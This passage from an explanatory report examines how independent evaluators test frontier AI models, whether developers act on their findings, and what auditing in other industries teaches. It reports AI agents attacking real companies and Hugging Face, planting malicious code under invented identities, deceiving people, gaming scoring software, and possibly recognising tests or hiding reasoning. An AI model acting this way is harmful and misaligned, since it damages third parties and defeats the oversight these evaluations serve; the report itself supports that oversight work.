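In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor might have cut those claims anyway, so readers cannot know whether METR cut them because it needed the companies to invite it back. Shlegeris says Redwood is less exposed because losing its official relationships with developers would not threaten its survival.

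Philanthropy brings a different kind of dependence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and measures AI progress, received $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, according to its *Funders* page. A large donor like this has no model to sell, but an evaluator could shrink quickly if the donor lost interest.

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks money pooled across the industry, or provided by governments, would be better. Pooled money would make it harder for one developer to punish a critic by ending a contract, but the developer could still refuse the critic access unless a law or a binding agreement guaranteed it.

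### What remains with the developer

Outside evaluators now help choose the measure and run the tests, though mostly on models that a developer supplies and for as long as the developer allows. An evaluator might do only one of these. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute helped choose the measure by writing tasks about fraud and impersonation, but no record shows it running a model.

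Outside evaluators can now advise on whether a model has reached a threshold, but they can't decide. METR can say publicly that Anthropic's argument is weak, but Anthropic still acts on its own verdict. Developers also still set their thresholds and decide whether to release their models. Anthropic made this division clear when it announced its work with Accenture: "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

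None of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release. Evaluators can only try to persuade someone who can, or embarrass the company into doing so. Suppose evaluators embedded at Larch's developer record a score of 79% and learn that the managers have raised the threshold to 80%. Under the terms Charnock and colleagues propose, they could object to the senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board. If the board did nothing, they could publish their objection in their next quarterly report, but that might be as much as thirteen weeks away, and Larch launches in six weeks.

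## Do outside evaluators find risks that developers miss?

Outside evaluators have found serious problems that developers missed, most clearly flaws in products and safeguards. But OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's dangerous cyber abilities months before a government institute published tests that confirmed them. In the summer of 2026, some outside tests also led AI models to attack real companies.

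### Flaws in products and safeguards

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites and software on a user's behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI found two new flaws, which under certain conditions could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

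CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. It had launched the product with both in place, so its own testing had evidently missed them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had much deeper access. From May 2025, it tried to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities.

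It is less clear that OpenAI had missed these flaws, because AISI was attacking prototypes that OpenAI was still improving, and OpenAI's own testers might have found some of them before launch. OpenAI also notes that real attackers would lack AISI's access and have much more trouble finding certain failures.

Both institutes also tested the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Developers may already have known about these vulnerabilities, since a company may release a model knowing that a determined expert could get past its filters.

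### Models that misbehave

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. The model often deceived people when this helped it reach a goal. Anthropic published the advice in its system card for Opus 4, but said its own staff had already seen much the same problem in early versions, which were too willing to follow harmful instructions. It released a later version after more training.

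METR found problems in Anthropic's risk report on the same model without running new tests. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotaging its work in a way that led to catastrophe. METR spent two months reviewing the unredacted report, internal evidence and written answers from staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft had listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, many of which Anthropic had dealt with by revising its report.

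Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what Opus 4 might do without writing it down. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any dangerous goals would probably have shown up in its written reasoning. METR replied that the model might have learned to act on such goals, or to recognise a test, without putting anything into words. If so, the reassuring results of Anthropic's behavioural tests would be weaker evidence of safety. METR thought this unlikely to matter for a model as limited as Opus 4.

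A question from METR led Anthropic to find a factual error. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic examined evidence it already had, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

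METR had little ability to catch errors it did not think to ask about. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra and outside tests gave opposite results. OpenAI had found Astra far more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect explicit safety restrictions. In one experiment, its staff gave both models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

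AISI tested Astra on simulated cyber exercises before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra invented fake identities and pushed such code into simulated open-source projects. It ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

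Both results can be right. A model may obey an explicit restriction and ignore one tempting target, yet still overstep when its instructions leave the limits unclear. AISI also switched off the filters meant to block such attacks and used AI models to simulate the outside world, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would do this. Even so, AISI's result was an important addition, because someone who had read only OpenAI's results would have concluded that Astra was safer than its predecessor in this respect and would have had no reason to suspect an exception.

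### Confirming what the developer already knew

AISI's cyber test results, published in December 2026, agreed with the developer's own. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI had deliberately put a weak path in its earlier networks for models to find, but it did not do so in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

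Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence even from a small test. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of such a run, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher. But the conditions favoured the model. AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9 adds in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

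AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI had suspected Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra in August and confirmed the rating on September 1, three months before AISI published. The order is less clear for GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13 and OpenAI gave its rating when it launched the model later that month.

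Outside confirmation is still useful because a company might exaggerate its model's power for publicity, and a government test on a separate network makes that explanation less likely. The security company Irregular, another outside evaluator, also found a large jump. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on "Easy" challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on "Hard" ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge, so this test can still measure further progress, unlike the ExploitBench test on which Astra scored 100%. But the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

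Outside evaluators can also misjudge the pace of progress. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

### What outsiders do not get to see

Evaluators who test only models that are about to launch cannot find dangers in models that a company does not plan to sell. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype for internal use only. Only insiders could have prevented the break-in, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

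METR and Redwood Research later found that the Hugging Face hacking incident was much larger than people had thought. About 700 AI agents had attacked the company directly, while earlier accounts suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found within four hours a way to cheat on any task in their hacking test, then spent days trying to fool the software that scored it.

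The published accounts don't show whether the outside evaluators or OpenAI first worked out the scale of the attack. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the evaluators and acknowledged that their work had informed its analysis. The evaluators had only six days on site, and OpenAI defined which week counted as the incident.

Short access also limits tests of finished models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they produce a worrying or surprising result, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand. The most thorough work, with outside experts and studies of human users, can take several more weeks.

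Screening models with automated tests first saves time but can miss dangers. If those tests flag 60% of dangerous models and the later work identifies 95% of those, the whole process catches only 57%, because the later testers never examine the other 40%. AISI considers it an open question how often its quick tests give false reassurance. A clean result from less than a week of testing, which is what AISI and Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, is therefore weak evidence of safety.

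### When the test itself does damage

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to learn the most dangerous things it can do. A mistake in the test environment can then harm people outside the test.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had been doing hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

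In one exercise, the made-up target's name matched a real company's web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks either. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had attacked a real website through a similar fault at Irregular.

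Anthropic's search had also missed an incident from January, which its staff found in August while collecting transcripts to give METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The outside review helped even before METR read anything, because Anthropic's staff had to gather the evidence and looked at it again.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had been told that everything around them was simulated. It later concluded that the models had shown bias in dismissing strong evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that its pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

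AISI also had an accident that month. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had disabled their cyber filters. Between July 25 and 28, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

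AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. The institute's investigation found no resulting harm. But it had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. Errors in some instructions also led the agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope.

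The accident was the first time AISI had seen a model deceive real people in this way without specific prompting. Anthropic had identified Mythos 5's malicious package only four days earlier, so the developer and an outside evaluator found signs of the same recklessness in the same week, both because containment had failed.

These accidents show that adding evaluators adds risk. Each new organisation that runs a powerful model without safeguards is another place where containment can fail, so it needs security as strong as the developer's. The accidents are not evidence that outsiders are more careless than developers, since the Hugging Face break-in began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

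### Why these cases cannot show who catches more

Developers usually test first, so the flaws that outside evaluators find afterwards don't show who is better at finding flaws. Suppose a developer finds and repairs 90 flaws before inviting a university laboratory, which finds 10 more. The laboratory had no chance to find the first 90, and might have found all of them or none. But the public reads about 10 flaws that the developer missed and may conclude that the laboratory is better at finding them.

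Selective publication also distorts the evidence. Evaluators have more reason to publicize an alarming finding, while a week of testing that finds nothing may go unmentioned. Companies choose which collaborations to describe, and they have more reason to describe those in which they quickly fixed the problem. They also disclose little about the flaws they find themselves. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, by its own staff and outsiders, but doesn't say how many flaws this work found, so readers can't compare its results with AISI's dozen or so reports.

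Some of the secrecy is sensible, but when developers and outside evaluators describe flaws only in general terms, readers cannot tell whether both found the same ones.

Even full disclosure would not settle what to count. AISI counted 19 actions but says that they cluster into a few connected behaviours. Anthropic counted four incidents, which took place over seven runs. If one weakness in a filter allowed fifty successful jailbreaks, a company could record one flaw or fifty. Without a common list and a rule for merging duplicates, either side could look better just by dividing its findings more finely.

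### How to estimate what both sides missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If 30% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, could also compare two teams of testers.

Suppose the developer's staff and an outside team each examine the same version of Larch, without seeing each other's results. Insiders find 40 flaws and outsiders find 30, of which 12 are the same. The outsiders have therefore found 12 of the insiders' 40 flaws, or 30%. If they were just as likely to find any other flaw, their 30 discoveries are also about 30% of the total:

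estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain unfound.

| | Outsiders found | Outsiders missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders found | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Insiders missed | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

In this example, the insiders catch 40% of the flaws and the outsiders catch 30%, but the outsiders find 18 flaws that the insiders missed. A developer could therefore be wrong to rely on its own team alone, even if that team is the stronger one.

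The estimate assumes that one team is no more likely to find a flaw if the other team has found it too. That assumption fails if both teams use similar methods, because they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose Larch really has 100 flaws, but similar methods raise the overlap from 12 to 20. The formula then gives a total of 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 different flaws, so they would believe that only 10 remained when the true number was 50.

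Some flaws may be impossible for either team to find. If both rely on the same automated attack tool, Larch could have another 60 flaws that the tool can never find. The three counts would stay the same, and the estimate would be 60 too low. An outside team that copies the developer's methods therefore adds little and makes the model look safer than it is.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If insiders concentrate on cyber flaws and outsiders on biology, they may find only three of the same flaws, and the formula would give a total of 400. When the overlap is small, the result is also sensitive to chance. With nine shared flaws instead of 12, the estimate would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80. A third team with different methods would help show whether the first two were unusually likely to find the same flaws.

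In a fair trial, both teams would work on an unchanged copy of the model, with the same access and similar hours, and neither would fix anything until the end. When AISI and OpenAI worked together in 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round of attacks. This was a sensible way to improve the product, but it kept changing the set of flaws to be found. A neutral referee would use a rule written beforehand to decide when both teams had found the same flaw, and would count severe flaws separately so that many trivial ones could not outweigh them.

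Secrecy would be less of an obstacle because the referee could keep every flaw confidential and publish only how many flaws each team found, how many they found in common and how many hours they spent. The method works only for things that testers can list and match, such as jailbreaks and security holes. It could not settle a dispute between METR and Anthropic over what Opus 4 might do without writing it down.

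## Do outside findings change what companies do?

An outside evaluator can find a flaw in a model, but usually only the developer can fix it. Sometimes the developer acts fast, as OpenAI did when it fixed the two flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. Companies choose which of these cases to publish, so researchers who want to know how often companies act have to start from the findings and check whether the developer responded to each one.

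*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026) examined 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For most of the serious findings in those reports, it found no public record of a specific fix that the company had linked to the finding.

### How the researchers counted

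The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Many such findings, like a low score on a test of dangerous skills, give a company nothing to fix, so the researchers picked out 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard. They used developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as irrelevant. Of the 211, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

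They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

Suppose a university group reports that Larch, an AI model, can solve 79% of the group's laboratory problems. The developer would get credit for announcing that it had added a biology filter because of the report. It would get no credit for replying that it takes biological risks seriously, or for adding the filter without mentioning the group.

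By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%) had no response on record. The researchers also documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing response can mean

The researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This does not show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, because a company can fix a problem without telling anyone.

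The public record doesn't show how many of the 179 findings companies acted on, because companies may not give public credit for every fix that outsiders prompt. If they always give credit, they acted on 25 findings. If they give it half the time, they acted on about 50, and if they give it for only one fix in five, about 125, or 70%.

Companies have the same legal and security reasons to keep quiet about a fix as about a finding. Reporting is also generally poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that some analyses suggest the quality of reporting has declined. Outsiders have little chance of filling the gaps. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened when research models from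 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently compromised other organisations' systems. Outsiders cannot discover, reproduce or verify many repairs either.

The attribution requirement is strict because a looser one would count more fixes with unclear causes, making it harder to tell whether outsiders had any influence. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 more training before releasing it, but both Apollo Research and Anthropic's own staff had found problems in an early version, so it is hard to say whether Apollo's advice led to the extra training.

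The definition also leaves out justified refusals to act. If a company investigates a finding and correctly concludes that the evaluator made a mistake, it has responded well, but it has no mitigation to announce.

Because the study starts from published reports, it can miss both successes and failures. An evaluator may tell a developer about a flaw privately and never publish it because the developer fixes it at once. A company may also insist on cutting an alarming finding from a report and then do nothing about it. Later findings also had less time to draw a response. One from August 2026 had less than four months before the study appeared, while one from March 2023 had more than three and a half years.

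The result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which findings were adverse and which were significant. Casper also co-wrote the proposals by Charnock and colleagues for stronger outside assessment, which is a good reason for someone else to classify a sample of the findings independently. But disputes over classification would have to be very large to overturn the result. A critic would have to show that 129 of the 154 unanswered findings did not belong in the count to bring the share without a response down to half. The share would also fall to half if companies had quietly fixed only 65 of the problems in those unanswered findings.

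The figure of 25 may also be too high, because it includes fixes that companies announced but that may not work.

Evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by choosing 50 of the 154 unanswered findings at random and repeating the original tests on the models now in use. If 30 of those problems were gone, the best estimate for all 154 would be about 92. Adding the 25 documented fixes, assuming they all work, would bring the total to about 117 of the 179, or 65%. That would be reassuring about safety, but it would not show that the outside findings led to the improvements, because a company might have found the same problems itself or replaced the model for other reasons.

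Until someone does this, the study is strong evidence that the public cannot tell whether developers act on outside findings, but only weak evidence of how often they do.

### Why access is not enough

Developers have mostly answered such worries by offering evaluators more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects to this answer in its title, and discusses how to make sure the results are useful now that leading companies have promised to let outsiders see their operations.

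Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, but a test result is evidence that a model is safe only if a safe model is more likely to produce it than a dangerous one. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a safe model passes a test 95% of the time while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%.

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It will get a clean result 60% of the time, and a model with a clean result will have about a 7% chance of being dangerous. The results can differ this much even if the evaluator spends the same three weeks in the same building in both cases. Apollo Research (2026) warns about this problem, which it calls evaluation awareness, and says that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals, to deal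 with it.

More access therefore helps only if it is the kind needed to answer the question. For example, the METR and Redwood staff who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not question the model involved. An evaluator who has an employee's badge but cannot rerun the decisive experiment might end up with less evidence than a remote evaluator who can.

Weak evidence is also easier for a company to set aside. If an evaluator reports that a model "may" hide its intentions, managers who want to launch can reasonably call this unproven. The company can still truthfully tell the public that outsiders had full access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

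### From a finding to a decision

*Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report evaluations, says that audits work only if the underlying evaluations are rigorous and "effectively integrated into decision-making". The Belfer Center study compares evaluators' accountability structures with those of established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond to findings more consistently.

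This is plausible, but an independent scientist who discovers that a medicine is dangerous cannot order its maker to withdraw it either. The scientist can tell a regulator, who can act. AI evaluators may not need an inspector's powers themselves if they can send their findings to someone who has them. It is also hard to say whether 86% is unusual without knowing how often companies in those industries respond to findings from outsiders with no legal power.

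Embedded evaluators report a score of 79% for Larch six weeks before launch. A duty to respond would require a named manager to accept the finding or explain in writing why it is wrong. A deadline would ensure that the answer came early enough to affect the launch. If the developer had ten days to answer and fifteen to make a repair, and the evaluators had ten to test it, the process would end a week before launch. Without a deadline, the developer could wait until spring, when Larch would already be on sale, and still keep a promise to respond.

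The retest matters because a fix can look more effective than it is. Larch's engineers might add a filter that blocks the 40 questions the evaluators found most worrying. If the evaluators reworded those questions and Larch's model answered 30 of them, the filter would have blocked only the original wording and left most of the danger in place. Larch could still announce the filter, credit the evaluators and be counted as having responded. Publishing both the finding and the retest would let other people see how much the filter had fixed.

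AI developers have adopted parts of this process, mostly by choice. They have adopted publication most fully, although companies often control some of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators of one developer's model could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. The company also wrote its own summary of their main findings. Readers can often learn what an evaluator found, but it is harder to learn what the company did in response.

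Retests happen when a developer wants them, as when OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute went through several rounds of attack and repair in 2025. Developers have been slower to promise that outsiders will check their results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's policy 90% for sharing evaluation results with the public, officials and the company's board, but only 50% for replication, because the policy didn't require third parties to repeat the tests.

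Companies mostly have no general duty to respond to outside findings and no deadline for doing so. The five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum letter do not require a company to answer a finding, fix a problem by a certain date or allow a retest, though the letter says its list is not comprehensive.

The proposal by Charnock and colleagues covers more of the steps. After each report, the developer would publish a plan listing the recommendations it will adopt, and later report on its progress. The evaluators would test whether the fixes kept working. Their quarterly reports would list every outstanding recommendation, so a developer that did nothing would face the same criticism every three months. If the company's own oversight bodies failed to resolve a very serious concern, it would eventually go to a government body. For now this is only a proposal, and even under it a developer could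 decline to adopt any of the evaluators' recommendations.

Legislators have focused on ensuring that assessments take place. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its new law, SB 315. Neither provision specifies what a developer must do when an evaluator finds that a model is dangerous.

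### Why a finding needs a threshold

A duty to respond would achieve little if the developer could answer every finding by saying that it considers the risk acceptable. Someone has to decide beforehand which risks are unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria while planning, before it identifies or analyses any risks. It later compares the risks it found with those criteria and decides whether to accept or reduce them.

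If everyone has agreed that Larch needs stronger safeguards at 75%, the evaluators' result of 79% means that it needs them. The developer can dispute the result, but it can't accept the result and launch Larch without them. If there is no agreed threshold, the developer can do so without breaking a rule. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as providing "additional evidence" for claims about what models can do and how well their safeguards work, but the company receiving that evidence still decides how much weight to give it.

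This may partly explain why so many serious findings have no recorded response, even though the Belfer Center researchers took their hazards from the developers' own frameworks. A finding can concern a danger that a framework covers without showing that the model has crossed the framework's threshold. One successful jailbreak, for example, does not prove that a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a weapon. It shows a weakness in the safeguards, and developers seldom publish how many weaknesses, and of what severity, would be too many. They could publish a rule that, for example, if outsiders find a single method that defeats the filters on more than half of 50 dangerous requests, the developer must repair the filters and pass a retest before launch.

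Such a rule would also have to cover unclear results. Suppose that Larch scores anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on the software around it. The developer can release Larch if evaluators must prove that it scores above 75% to stop the launch, but has to wait if the developer must prove that it scores below 75%. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the campaign group Torchbearer Community, argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that evaluations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. That is a fair criticism of a system that allows release unless outsiders demonstrate danger. But the same evaluators could work under the opposite rule, so the criticism applies more to the default than to the testing.

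Alfour also argues that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them, according to Torchbearer Community's summary in *Evaluating AI capabilities*. But requiring action would make mistakes do more harm. METR's first estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete was about twice its corrected one, and an automatic rule might have blocked a release because of the error. A developer would therefore need a chance to contest a finding before it took effect, ideally with someone other than its own managers deciding the dispute.

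A rule that let evaluators' findings stop a launch would also give companies a much stronger reason to refuse evaluators access. METR had to let companies withdraw quietly to persuade them to join a project that could do no more than embarrass them. Such a rule would therefore probably have to give evaluators a legal right of access.

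## What have other industries learned about separating the test from the approval?

Regulators of factories, aircraft and medicines also deal with companies that know their products better than anyone else and profit when those products pass. They have divided testing and approval in different ways. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who picks and pays the tester. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees judge whether much of an aircraft met the rules. Drug companies run their own trials, but a government agency decides whether they can sell the drug. In many of those trials, an outside committee applies limits that the trial's researchers wrote down before they had any results.

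### Who picks and pays the tester

Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to recertify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But the price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

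Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the average cost of the work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000.
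- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the engineers'.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%.

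Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining it.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report leniently. Without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. The Gujarat results would therefore give little direct support to an AI reform that copied only the central pool.

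More honest reports also led some plants to pollute less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants improved. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants probably improved most because an honest report was most likely to get them penalized. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

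J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, with software choosing the auditor and plants paying a fixed fee. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often rely on other authorities to close a plant.

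AI evaluators mostly work under something like Gujarat's old system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers either invite them or pay them. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, but it works best with many evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks, a developer will soon be assigned each of them again, and both sides will have reason to stay on good terms. Random assignment might also give a difficult biology test to the weakest of the three.

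Re-checks would need to cover a larger share of the tests in AI. An auditor who falsifies ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, has an 89% chance of getting caught. At the same re-check rate, an evaluator who skews one important result on one model has only a 20% chance of getting caught. Since developers release few major models, a second team could repeat every important test.

The Gujarat engineers had a great advantage because everyone agreed what to measure and how. With Larch, two honest teams could get 71% and 79% by setting up the test differently. A team checking the first result would have to copy the original set-up exactly to catch a dishonest evaluator, but try a different one to find out whether the original test was any good.

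### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings show the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between the two dates to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

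While only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. The difference disappeared after S&P also switched to charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

That is a modest bias, but the money at stake grew. The three largest agencies increased their combined annual revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex financial products, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Many of those products contained risky mortgages. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports that a two-year Senate inquiry concluded that inaccurate top ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis". We can't tell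 from the inquiry how much of the inaccuracy came from the fees. The agencies may also have made honest mistakes about the mortgage market, as many investors did, although Insurance Journal (2011) reports that Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own internal warnings.

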